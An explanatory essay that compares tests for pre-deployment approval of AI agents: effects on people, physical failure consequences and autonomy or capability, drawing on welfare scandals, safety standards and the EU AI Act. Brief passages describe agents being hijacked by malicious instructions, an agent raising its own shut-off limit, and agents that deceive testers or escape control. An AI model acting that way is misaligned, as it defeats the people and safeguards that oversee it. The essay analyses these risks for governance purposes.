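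From October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to detect fraud. When a claimant's records did not match an employer's, the system sent a questionnaire, and if the answer was late or unsatisfactory, it could issue a finding of fraud by itself. Some mismatches arose because the software had spread a person's earnings evenly over weeks in which they had not worked. Penalties could reach four times the disputed amount, and the state collected them from wages and tax refunds. The state stopped the fully automated findings in 2015. Its own review, as Robert Charette reported in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018, found that 85% of the 40,195 findings the system made alone were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 in which staff had some part. Together that is roughly 44,000 false findings.

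Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme compared the income welfare recipients had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. Where the government lacked fortnightly figures, it divided the annual income by 26. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year and nothing for the other half, and claimed benefits only while out of work. Averaging gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, so the person appears to have hidden income in the 13 fortnights when they truthfully reported none. The recipient then had to prove the calculation wrong, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

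When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at more than A$1.7 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. The department had accepted in 2017 that about a fifth of people who received a first letter owed nothing. That share understates the failure, because the government conceded in 2019 that averaging alone could not lawfully establish a debt.

In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority used a scoring system that learned from past cases and included nationality as a factor. Officials received the highest-scoring applications with no explanation of the scores. The damage came largely from the way the authority applied the law. A parent who could not document a small part of their childcare costs could lose the whole year's benefit and owe tens of thousands of euros. About 70,000 parents later sought compensation, and the authorities have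 recognised more than half as victims. That share does not measure the model's error rate, because parents applied for compensation on their own initiative and many of the wrongful demands had other causes. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

None of these systems was an AI agent, and Robodebt's central step was simple division. Robodebt would have ranked near the bottom on a test of capability or autonomy in the modern sense, but near the top on any sensible test of effects. All three programs involved serious decisions about a very large number of people and put the burden of proof on those least able to meet it. An agent that reads documents and asks follow-up questions might have avoided Robodebt's averaging mistake, although it could make subtler mistakes on the same scale.

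These cases also show that exempting simple tools can weaken an effects test. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* excludes any system that automates calculations or applies clear legal rules without replacing judgement. A department could have described Robodebt that way, though its averaging is better read as replacing judgement, because an officer would previously have asked for payslips. The guide also lists the Canada Revenue Agency, which pays the country's child benefit, among the bodies excluded by their own legislation. A Canadian version of the Dutch affair could therefore happen in an agency that never has to score its system's impact.

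Many such programs now use software. TechTonic Justice, an American advocacy group, counts 42 million low-income people as exposed to AI-related decisions in SNAP, the federal food assistance program. The count includes people who receive exactly what they are owed, so it doesn't measure harm, but it gives an idea of how far a single error like Robodebt's could spread.

### Is "significant" too vague?

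Critics of an effects test usually complain that nobody can tell in advance what "significant" means. The complaint has some merit. The European data protection authorities conceded in their guidelines that they could not say precisely where the threshold lies. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court held that Uber's automatic matching of drivers with passengers had no similarly significant effect on the drivers, but in 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that it did, because the matching influences what they earn. In Britain, the data protection regulator's draft impact assessment for new guidance on automated decisions, ICO (2026), reports uncertainty about the scope of the rules.

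The threshold is harder to apply when harm is indirect. *When is a decision automated?*, an analysis of automated decisions and fundamental rights, describes how the UK Home Office sorted visa applicants into three risk levels from 2015 to 2020, partly by nationality. Officials examined applicants in the higher levels more closely. An honest applicant might never notice this extra scrutiny, which is not itself a refusal, but if one nationality always receives it, more of its applicants will probably be refused.

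California and Colorado reduce the vagueness by listing domains. This works for most cases but leaves the same kind of gaps as Annex III. Businesses told the California Privacy Protection Agency in its consultation (*FSOR Appendix B*) that the definitions were still too broad, and the agency disagreed.

Scoring is less exact than it looks. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* cover a model that predicts whether recalculating an old unemployment insurance claim would change the benefit. The department can close claims where the model predicts no change. It estimated that the model was 90% accurate on those claims, and said the worst case would be the model marking a claim as unchanged when the person was owed more money. It also answered that its clients were not particularly vulnerable and that the stakes were not very high. The raw score was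 30, which placed the model at Level I, where neither expert review nor notice is required.

Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* used the same version of the tool to assess an assistant for pay officers working through a backlog of federal employees' pay cases. The assistant only gives advice. But this department answered that its clients were particularly vulnerable and the project was under intense public scrutiny, and each answer added three points. The mitigation discount reduced the raw score from 54 to 46, at Level II. One department treated government employees with pay problems as vulnerable, while another did not treat people claiming unemployment insurance that way. Scores that depend on such answers are not measurements, even though both answers may have seemed reasonable to the staff who gave them.

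The vagueness of "significant" is a weaker objection than its supporters claim. Stopping a subsistence benefit, refusing a job and accusing someone of fraud are significant on any reading. All three welfare cases were of this kind, and the harm did not come from doubt about whether a debt of thousands of dollars counted. Many fields of law rely on words like "reasonable", and published examples and court decisions gradually settle their meaning. The vagueness is a problem for borderline decisions, such as ride allocation, personalised prices or extra scrutiny. A legislature that wants to require prior approval, and not just a notice, would do well to name the clearest decisions and keep the general wording for lighter duties.

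### How the effects test sorts the four agents

The benefits agent is the clearest case. Stopping a payment has a legal effect under Article 22. Public benefits are also one of Colorado's seven domains, but the law requires a deployer to be a "person doing business in Colorado", and it is uncertain whether a city office is one. A US federal agency would have to treat a similar agent as high-impact, and only California's rules don't cover the benefits agent.

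The hiring agent makes or prepares decisions that all these rules treat as serious. Losing a job opportunity is just as bad when a recruiter clicks to confirm the decision. However, that confirmation may take the agent outside a law that covers only decisions software makes alone or largely alone.

The waterworks agent makes no decisions about individuals, so Article 22, both state laws and Canada's directive do not cover it, even though a dosing error could poison a whole town. OMB's merged category does cover it, but only because OMB added health, safety and infrastructure to a test about rights. Anyone who uses the effects test has to either accept this gap or add a second test.

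The office agent belongs in the highest-risk class when it ranks job applicants but not when it sorts receipts, regardless of how its provider markets it. Colorado's law exempts technology that answers questions or generates content in plain language, provided that its acceptable-use policy forbids consequential decisions and nobody markets, configures or intends it for them. An employer who configured the agent to rank candidates would end that exemption. The provider might never find out, and the applicants would find out only if the employer gave them the notice that the law requires.

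## The view that the consequences of physical failure should decide

Tests based on rights mostly miss the waterworks agent, because the harm it could do is physical. Safety engineers, who have dealt with such harm for decades, rank a function by how badly its failure would hurt people, how often people are exposed to the danger and whether they could avoid the harm. The higher the rank, the stronger the evidence they demand before anyone switches the system on.

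### The safety engineer's case

A function, in this sense, is one job the equipment does, such as keeping chlorine within safe limits. An agent at a treatment plant might do twenty jobs, of which two could hurt somebody, and a single label for the whole agent can't separate those two from the rest. The engineer would want strict evidence for those two but not for the monthly energy report.

The rank depends largely on physical facts that an inspector can check before anyone installs the agent. It doesn't depend on how advanced the technology is or how the provider describes it. If the dosing tank holds too little chemical to poison the supply, no error by the agent can do so, and fitting a smaller tank may protect the supply more than improving the model would.

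The approach does need someone to foresee the failure and judge it correctly. Boeing's method was sound enough, but the company was too optimistic in assuming that pilots would quickly recognise and correct an unwanted activation of the 737 MAX's flight-control software. Partly because of that assumption, it wrongly rated the failure "major", two grades below "catastrophic", so the software could rely on a single sensor. After two crashes killed 346 people, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had not adequately considered how a burst of simultaneous cockpit alerts would affect the pilots' response.

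### Safety integrity levels

The best-known ranking comes from IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems that dates from the late 1990s and was last revised in 2010. The standard defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each corresponding to a range of tolerable rates of dangerous failure.

| Level | Function in constant use: dangerous failures per hour | Function needed at most once a year: chance of failing when needed |
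|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

To choose a level, engineers can use a risk graph, which is a decision tree with four questions.

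1. How bad is the harm? The grades run from a minor injury, through permanent injury or one death, to several deaths and finally very many.
2. Are people in the danger zone rarely, or most of the time?
3. Can they sometimes avoid the harm, or almost never?
4. How likely is the dangerous event if the safety function is missing but every other safeguard is in place?

The next table shows the part of the graph for people who are in danger most of the time and can almost never avoid the harm.

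| Harm | Event very unlikely | Event unlikely | Event fairly likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent injury or one death | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| Several deaths | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
| Very many deaths | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | One safety system is not enough |

The standard presents its graph as an example, and each industry has to calibrate its own. Two competent teams can therefore reach different levels for the same pump, but they have to write down their four answers, so a reviewer can see where they disagree.

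Carmakers use a related method, set out in ISO 26262. They grade severity from 1 to 3, exposure from 1 to 4 and controllability from 1 to 3, where 3 means that a driver could hardly prevent the accident. The standard gives the resulting levels in a table, but adding the three grades produces the same result. A total of 10 means level D, the strictest, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Below that, ordinary quality management is enough. A steering failure at motorway speed scores 3 for severity, 4 for exposure and 3 for controllability, so it is level D. Because the controllability grade assumes that somebody is driving, many functions move up a level or two in a driverless car, even with the same hardware.

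### How much testing a low failure rate needs

Suppose that an agent has run for T hours without a dangerous failure. If failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in that time is e^(−λT). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/T ≈ 3/T.

To show a rate below one in a million per hour, T must therefore be about three million hours. A single installation would need 342 years. A thousand identical ones could do it in 125 days if none fails. If one does, the bound rises to about 4.7/T, so the fleet has to run for a combined 4.7 million hours.

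That covers only the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2. Each further level multiplies the hours by ten, so demonstrating a rate at the top of the SIL 4 range takes 300 million hours. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same reasoning to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). A self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no deadlier than American drivers.

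The formula also underestimates the risk from AI agents because it assumes that the software stays the same and that test conditions match real use. If the provider replaces the language model after two million hours, those hours provide little evidence about the new one. A thousand copies of one agent also share the same flaws, so an unusual storm or a malicious instruction could make many of them fail on the same day.

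Engineers have long known that testing alone can't justify the highest levels. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued this for software in general in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). IEC 61508 gets around this by prescribing how people must write and check the program at each level, which works best when a reviewer can trace every line to a requirement. Nobody can trace a language model's billions of parameters to requirements that way. TR 5469, a 2024 ISO and IEC technical report on functional safety and AI, includes a class of AI technology for which no known set of methods gives adequate assurance. A large language model in direct control of a dangerous process probably belongs in that class.

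### The waterworks agent on the risk graph

In May 2000, bacteria from farm manure entered a well in Walkerton, an Ontario town of about 5,000 people, and the chlorination was too weak to kill the bacteria. Seven people died and about 2,300 fell ill. No AI was involved, but an agent that let the chlorine run low after heavy rain could cause an outbreak as severe.

The harm is therefore several deaths. People drink the water every day and can't see or taste the bacteria, so they are constantly exposed and have almost no way to avoid the harm. The likelihood is the hardest to judge, since nobody has long records of language-model agents running waterworks. If it is graded "unlikely", the middle grade, the graph gives SIL 3. If the agent alone keeps the chlorine safe, SIL 3 allows it no more than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. Proving that through operation would take 30 million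 hours, or 34 years at a hundred identical plants.

The usual safeguard when an AI agent runs a water treatment plant is a separate, simple device that measures the chlorine and shuts off the supply when the level is wrong. The public inquiry into the drinking-water outbreak in Walkerton, Ontario, concluded that continuous monitors at the well would have prevented it.

With a separate shut-off device, the agent itself doesn't have to be as reliable. IEC 61508 doesn't allow a claimed dangerous failure rate below one in 100,000 hours for an ordinary control system that isn't built to the standard, so this calculation assumes that rate for the agent. If the shut-off fails at most once in every 100 times it is needed, the two fail together about once in 10 million hours, which is the SIL 3 limit. The 3/T rule works for trials as well as hours, so 300 successful test trips in a row would support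 the figure for the shut-off. The agent would need 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure, which a hundred plants could accumulate in 125 days.

Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the failures are independent. If the agent and the shut-off read the same faulty sensor, both fail at once. If the agent can change the shut-off's settings, it might raise the limit to stop what looks like a nuisance alarm. An older controller could do that only if somebody had programmed it to. A safety engineer assessing an agent would therefore have to consider what it can access as well as its assigned task.

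### Products that can injure people

Article 6(1) of the EU AI Act applies this reasoning to products. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an AI system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that must undergo a third-party conformity assessment under one of the safety laws in Annex I.

The assessment condition serves as a proxy for severity, because EU lawmakers generally require outside checks for complex or dangerous products. Annex I includes lifts, toys, pressure equipment, gas appliances and medical devices. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission expects most smart thermostats, washing machines and refrigerators to stay outside the high-risk category, because a failure would usually cause only discomfort or a higher bill.

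A high-risk system doesn't always need an outside assessor. Some product laws let manufacturers check their own products if they have fully applied the official standards, and the Commission's draft still treats AI in those products as high-risk. In the 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council kept this option for manufacturers that also apply standards covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Most of the Act doesn't apply directly to vehicles, aircraft and trains, which are in Section B of Annex I, so the law for each sector has to impose the requirements.

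Medical devices have a finer scale. Under the EU's 2017 regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default. It moves to IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. An outside body assesses all three classes, so AI in them meets the assessment condition in Article 6(1). Much of the simplest software falls outside Article 6(1) because it is in class I, where manufacturers usually assess their own products. The United States goes further for its highest class, also called class III. The Food and Drug Administration must approve most of these devices before sale, which is pre-deployment approval in the strict sense.

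Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also requires government approval. The Secretary of State may authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene. Ministers must write principles that aim for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". A company must answer for how each authorised vehicle drives, and journeys with no responsible person on board also need a licensed operator. A fleet can't drive hundreds of millions of miles before it is allowed on the road, so the decision has to rest partly on simulation, track tests and the company's own safety argument.

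### Critical infrastructure

Article 6(1) covers products, so it rarely applies to a waterworks. Annex III covers waterworks instead. It includes AI systems intended as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, managing road traffic, or supplying homes and businesses with water, gas, heat or power. The European Commission's help desk page *Critical Infrastructure* gives examples from the draft guidelines.

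| Sector | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Water | A pressure sensor in a monitoring system; a forecast of sewage overflows that affect drinking water | No example |
| Road traffic | A system that adjusts traffic lights to the traffic | Traffic analysis that doesn't itself trigger changes |
| Gas | No example | Maintenance forecasts for a pipeline with independent safety systems |
| Electricity | Detecting anomalies to support decisions on load, stability or shutdown | Forecasting demand where other systems handle safety |
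| Digital | Control of fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Handling customers' fault reports |

Most of these examples fit the engineer's approach. The pipeline tool, for instance, is not high-risk because the existing safety systems work without it. Other examples are harder to explain. A translation tool for transport staff is high-risk because control rooms and drivers need to understand each other. A system that forecasts imbalances in the power grid is not high-risk because the Commission finds no direct link between the system and the harm, although it accepts that the system's errors could affect the grid's stability and lead to faults in the electricity supply. Anomaly detection for the grid appears in both the high-risk and the non-high-risk examples, and a provider could struggle to distinguish the two descriptions.

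The European Commission's draft adds a condition unrelated to how severe a failure would be at a particular site. Its chapter on Annex III counts a system as high-risk infrastructure AI only if the operator is a "critical entity", which a member state identifies under a separate EU directive on resilience. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a guide from the law firm McCann FitzGerald, calls this a "narrow gateway" and points out that the same system falls outside the entry when another operator uses it. A utility serving a city is more likely to be a critical entity than one serving a town of Walkerton's size, yet people in the town face the same danger from each glass of water. Annex III doesn't clearly require this reading, since "critical" comes directly before "digital infrastructure" and not before the supply of water.

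### The 2026 change to "safety component"

Both routes to high-risk status depend on the term "safety component", defined in Article 3(14) of the Act. Under the original definition, a component qualified if it fulfilled a safety function or if its failure "endangers the health and safety of persons or property". The July 2026 amendment kept both criteria and added that a component fulfils a safety function when its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property.

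The purpose test depends on what the provider writes in its instructions and sales material. The provider has less control over the result of the failure test, which depends on the system's design and on what happens when it breaks. The European Commission gives the example of software that makes a household gas boiler burn more efficiently. Saving energy is not a safety function, but the software is still a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide. Software that controls when lift doors close can qualify for the same reason.

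The amendment also added two paragraphs to Article 6. Paragraph 1a excludes systems "solely used for non-safety related aspects", such as automation, convenience, quality control or optimising performance. Paragraph 1b overrides that exclusion for any system whose failure "would endanger health and safety".

In recital 7, part of the amending law's explanatory introduction, the European Parliament and Council said they changed the old definition because it left providers unsure whether their systems qualified and risked extending high-risk status further than the danger justified. According to the European Parliament's summary of the 16 June vote, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), the change is meant to keep products whose AI only assists users or optimises performance from automatically facing high-risk duties, provided that a malfunction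 poses no risk to health or safety. Parliament adopted the text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

The same law moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B, so that manufacturers would not face overlapping rules. The Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the EU's Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Ståhl and Romani (2026), two officials of the European Trade Union Confederation, object in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*. They describe a forklift whose AI should brake before a collision but fails to recognise a colleague, and leaves no record that would explain why. They argue that workers have no AI-specific protection until the replacement requirements apply.

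The unions' complaint about timing is weaker than it appears, because the Act's own rules for AI in products don't start until the same date. Their complaint about content is stronger, because nobody yet knows how completely the Commission will carry the safeguards over, and a late or incomplete replacement would leave a gap. The unions also fear that narrowing the definition of "safety component" further could exclude AI-supported braking. The present wording covers such braking, since it exists to prevent injury and can cause injury when it fails.

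### Could an agent that runs a plant escape?

Suppose the provider of the waterworks agent never mentions safety. The provider's brochure advertises "plant automation and lower energy bills", and its instructions describe dosing as routine process control. The agent then has no stated safety function, so it fails the purpose test.

Recital 7 is worded in the provider's favour, but it does not exempt the agent. It lists automation and performance optimisation among the functions that do not count as safety functions, without the words "non-safety related aspects" that limit the exclusion in Article 6. That list only explains what a safety function is and does not change the failure test, and a recital can't override an article. To be excluded under paragraph 1a, the agent would have to be used solely for non-safety aspects of automation, and adding disinfectant to drinking water hardly qualifies.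 Even if a court disagreed, paragraph 1b would bring the agent back in, because a dosing failure would endanger health. On the wording of Articles 3 and 6, the agent is a safety component however carefully the provider's brochure describes it.

The failure test has one gap. Article 3(14) protects "persons or property", but paragraph 1b mentions only health and safety, so an optimising agent whose worst failure would flood an empty pumping station might stay excluded.

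The provider has better arguments under Annex III. It covers systems "intended to be used" as safety components, which refers to the provider's stated purpose. Under Recital 55 of the original Act, as reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, safety components of infrastructure protect the installation or people but are "not necessary in order for the system to function". An agent that runs the pumps is necessary, so on this description it is part of the plant's ordinary controls. The distinction seems to have been deliberate. Digital Watch's *The AI Act’s fine line on critical infrastructure* reported during the negotiations that members of the European Parliament were working on a proposal to separate management systems from safety components.

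The European Commission's draft follows recital 55. For infrastructure, it counts a system as a safety component only if the system performs one of six protective functions, such as detecting dangerous conditions, triggering a safe stop or supervising another safety system. The failure test, which covers the gas boiler, cannot qualify a system on its own. Read literally, the draft would make an AI alarm that monitors the chlorine level high-risk, but might not do the same for the agent that sets that level.

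That result isn't certain even under the draft. One of the six functions is limiting possible harm by controlling how the infrastructure behaves, and a provider would find it hard to deny that chlorine dosing does this. The traffic-light example supports this reading, because the system both runs the junction and keeps cars from colliding. The Commission also published the draft in May, before paragraph 1b became law, so it will have to account for a provision that makes failure decisive in the final version. A court that gave the article priority over the recital would probably classify the agent as high-risk.

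It is reasonable to keep the entry narrow. Almost every controller in a power station or waterworks can contribute to an accident, so a very broad failure test could make the whole control room high-risk. Utilities also have to meet other safety rules, such as drinking water limits. The risk graph handles the problem of breadth better than recital 55 does, because it gives credit for independent safeguards. The Commission's draft similarly directs providers to consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm. The waterworks agent could reasonably stay outside the strictest class if it has a separate shut-off, but otherwise the fact that it also runs the pumps should not exempt it.

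If the Commission keeps its draft condition, an easier way to avoid the classification is to use the agent at a utility that no member state has identified as critical, which requires no redesign or clever wording.

### How physical consequences sort the four agents

The waterworks agent ranks highest, at SIL 3 on the assumptions above if nothing else protects the water. It should be redesigned before it is licensed, because a cheap, independent shut-off removes most of the danger. An authority that approves such agents could usefully spend its time checking that they can't access the shut-off's settings.

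The benefits agent has no level because safety engineering deals with direct physical hazards. The Commission's draft likewise doesn't count purely financial loss as a danger. An error that wrongly stops ten thousand payments would therefore rank below a faulty lift door, even though a family that loses its income may skip meals or medicine. Anyone who counts the Dutch and Australian welfare scandals among the worst failures of automated systems can't accept physical consequences as the only test.

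The hiring agent also falls outside, since rejecting an applicant injures nobody directly.

The office agent has no rank while it sorts receipts or emails candidates. If its user connects it to a pump's control interface, its rank depends on what the pump can do, and someone has to work through the risk graph again from the first question. The provider could not have filled in that graph in advance, because the answers depend on equipment it has never seen.

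## The view that autonomy and capability should decide

Supporters of a test based on autonomy and capability think an agent that can plan, use tools and act unsupervised is dangerous almost anywhere, so the duties should apply to the agent itself, whatever its job. They would therefore grade the office agent before anyone connects it to equipment, while a safety engineer can't grade it until that happens.

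### The case for judging the agent itself

Small errors add up when nobody checks an agent's work along the way. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and a single mistake spoils the result. A 10-step task then succeeds about 90% of the time, but a 100-step task only 37% of the time. Someone who reviews the work every ten steps can catch a mistake before the agent builds on it any further.

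*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes two more dangers that exist in any workplace. Actions that are safe one at a time can do harm in combination. An outsider can also hijack an agent by feeding it malicious instructions, and gain whatever access it has. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues made the broadest version of the argument in *Science* in 2024, warning that growing capability and autonomy could lead to an irreversible loss of human control.

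Regulators have often used the amount of computation spent on training as a stand-in for capability. *Position* (2025), a paper on regulating agents by their autonomous action sequences, argues against that measure. Much of an agent's planning ability comes from computation it does while working on a task, which the measure doesn't count.

A system can have a lot of autonomy but very little capability, like a script that adds up invoices all night, or a lot of capability but very little autonomy, like a powerful model that must ask permission before every step.

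### Five levels set by the user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades an agent's autonomy by what the agent's design leaves for the user to do. Its example products date from June 2025.

| Level | User's role | What the user does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for help | Microsoft Copilot |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and work, and can take over at any point | OpenAI Operator |
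| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences when the agent asks | Gemini Deep Research |
| 4 | Approver | Resolves blockages and signs off consequential actions | Devin, a coding agent |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the logs and can only switch the agent off | The AI Scientist, a research agent |

Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels with an imagined agent that writes a report on the economic impact of generative AI, using the same model, tools and computer at every level. At level 1, the user looks for sources while the agent suggests search terms. At level 3, the agent plans the research but asks which topics to pursue. At level 4, it asks only for things like a password or approval of the report's format, and at level 5 it delivers the finished report. They conclude that developers choose how much autonomy an agent has, and that autonomy need not rise with capability.

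### How an autonomy certificate would work

Feng and colleagues propose a certificate that states the highest level at which an agent may operate.

1. The developer gives an independent body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is a documented argument that the agent will not exceed a particular level.
2. The body, which could be a government agency, a nonprofit or a company, runs its own private tests.
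3. If the results support the argument, the body issues a certificate for that level. Otherwise the developer revises the agent or the argument and tries again.
4. The developer stores the certificate with the agent's data, where other developers and other agents can read it.
5. If the developer changes the model, the tools or the environment, it must renew the certificate. A minor change could get a quicker review.

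In the suggested test, the tester sets a pass mark and runs the agent without human help. An agent that reaches the mark on all the main tasks is at level 5. If it falls short, the tester repeats the tasks with a person giving approvals, then advice, and so on until the agent passes.

This measures how much help an agent needs to succeed, which differs from how much it asks for before it acts. A clumsy agent that never asks could fail the first round and get a lower level than a skilled one, although it is just as unsupervised and more likely to break something. An authority would also need to test whether the agent does something consequential without asking when given the chance.

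A certificate would count as pre-deployment approval only if a law required one. Even then, it would show how independently the agent behaves, and the developer would have to show separately that the agent is safe.

### Four scales instead of one

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, think autonomy alone is not enough to characterize an agent. They grade agents from 0 to 5 on four properties: autonomy, efficacy (how far an agent can change its surroundings), goal complexity (how well it can break down and balance difficult goals) and generality (how wide a range of tasks it can do).

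They work out an agent's efficacy from a grid, and adding up points gives the same results. An agent that only observes its environment gets 0 in total. Otherwise, it gets 1 point for constrained influence on its environment, 2 for intermediate influence or 3 for comprehensive influence. It gets no extra points if the environment is simulated, 1 extra if people have to carry out what it proposes, and 2 extra if it acts on the physical world directly.

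| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, as a plain chatbot | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same autonomy score, but AlphaGo could affect only a game. A self-driving car is less general than a chatbot but far more able to injure someone. A regulator who used only an autonomy scale would miss both differences.

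The efficacy grid omits a setting in which many agents work. When the benefits agent stops a payment, the action is real, but no person carries it out and no machinery moves. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the grid a starting point that needs refinement. They also give no rule for combining the four scores into one class, so a legislature would have to decide, for example, whether a 5 for generality matters as much as a 5 for efficacy. A new tool can change an agent's profile even if its model stays the same, so they see a case for regularly reassessing agents in each deployment.

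### Measuring agency inside the model

Most tests of agents record whether the agent finishes a task, which mixes up intelligence with the tendency to act independently. In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) call that tendency agency and want to measure it separately. They divide it into preference rigidity (sticking to the same preferences across tasks), independent operation (going ahead without asking for clarification) and goal persistence (continuing despite obstacles).

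The proposed method would use a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. Researchers would record the activations in scenarios that bring out a trait such as persistence, then train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to recognise the pattern. The probe also gives a direction v in which the activations h change as persistence rises. Replacing h with h + αv should make the agent more persistent if α is positive and less persistent if it is negative.

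Regulators could then require that agents be tested under adversarial conditions before deployment, to check that they remain controllable and within their permitted level of agency. That level could be lower in sensitive fields, and insurers could charge more for agents that measure higher in agency. Nobody could develop or deploy an agent whose agency exceeded a fixed ceiling.

A developer could increase the number of approval prompts by adding a button, but that would be unlikely to improve a probe reading. Earlier researchers used such probes to read and change a chatbot's internal representation of its user's age, gender and education. Boddy and Joseph acknowledge that their proposal to measure agency with probes still needs empirical validation. A law that relied on it would also have to give testers access to the internals of commercial models.

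### Calls not to build some agents at all

Certificates and probes are useful only if tests can reveal the danger. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues doubt that tests can do this for highly capable long-term planning agents, which choose plans by how well they expect each one to serve a goal over a long period.

Cohen and colleagues argue that a sufficiently capable agent trained to maximise a reward has an incentive to deceive people and escape their control, because people can switch it off or change the reward. It also has an incentive to behave well during a test. If the test offers no real opportunity to escape, good behaviour is weak evidence that the agent is safe, and if it does offer one, the test is itself dangerous. They therefore propose that governments forbid developers to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, strictly control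 the resources needed to build them, and make reporting mandatory.

The reasoning is hard to fault for an ideal planner that only maximises its reward. It is less clear how closely agents built on language models resemble such a planner, since their training combines imitation of human text with several kinds of feedback. The ban also requires recognising a "sufficiently capable" agent before it exists.

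Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face would draw the line at agents that write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. At the lower levels of their five-level scale, a model may choose between branches of a program, pick a tool or decide when to continue, but people determine which functions exist. At the top level, the model can write and run new code without that restriction. They reviewed the risks and benefits for values such as privacy, equity and efficiency, and found that threats to safety, privacy and security grow as people give up control. They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by comparing warning systems.

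Their evidence is a review of research, news and companies' descriptions, so it shows how harm could arise but not how often. The line has also become harder to draw because ordinary coding agents now routinely write and run code. Much depends on the limits set in advance, such as an isolated computer or a list of permitted commands. With those in place, the proposal looks more like a rule about permissions than a ban on a type of product. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel similarly consider full autonomy undesirable unless the system's effects are wholly contained, its capabilities are limited and its behaviour is reliably aligned with what people want.

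### Systemic risk under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's rules on systemic risk apply to the general-purpose model underneath an agent. Under Article 51, a model is covered if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

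The Commission bases that decision on the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. They include the model's size, its training data, its number of users, and what evaluations show about its abilities, including its level of autonomy and the tools it can use. The Commission says that either autonomy or tool access can be decisive, so it could designate a model trained with less computation if it were unusually good at acting alone.

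The provider of a designated model must reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure and test it, including with adversarial tests. When managing risks, the provider must also consider how the model might act autonomously. The provider has to notify the Commission but doesn't need permission to release the model. The designation doesn't distinguish between deployments, since the benefits agent and an agent that plans dinners could use the same model.

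### When may a government block a model?

A dispute in the United States in October 2026 was about the stronger power to stop a release. Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*) reports that under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

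Under the draft bill, only the Commerce Department could seek to suspend a model, and it would have to persuade a federal court. Independent evaluators would check the companies' models and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. A company could pay its own evaluator if payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results", according to the wording quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). A company could release a model unless the government proved it dangerous, which is close to the opposite of a licence.

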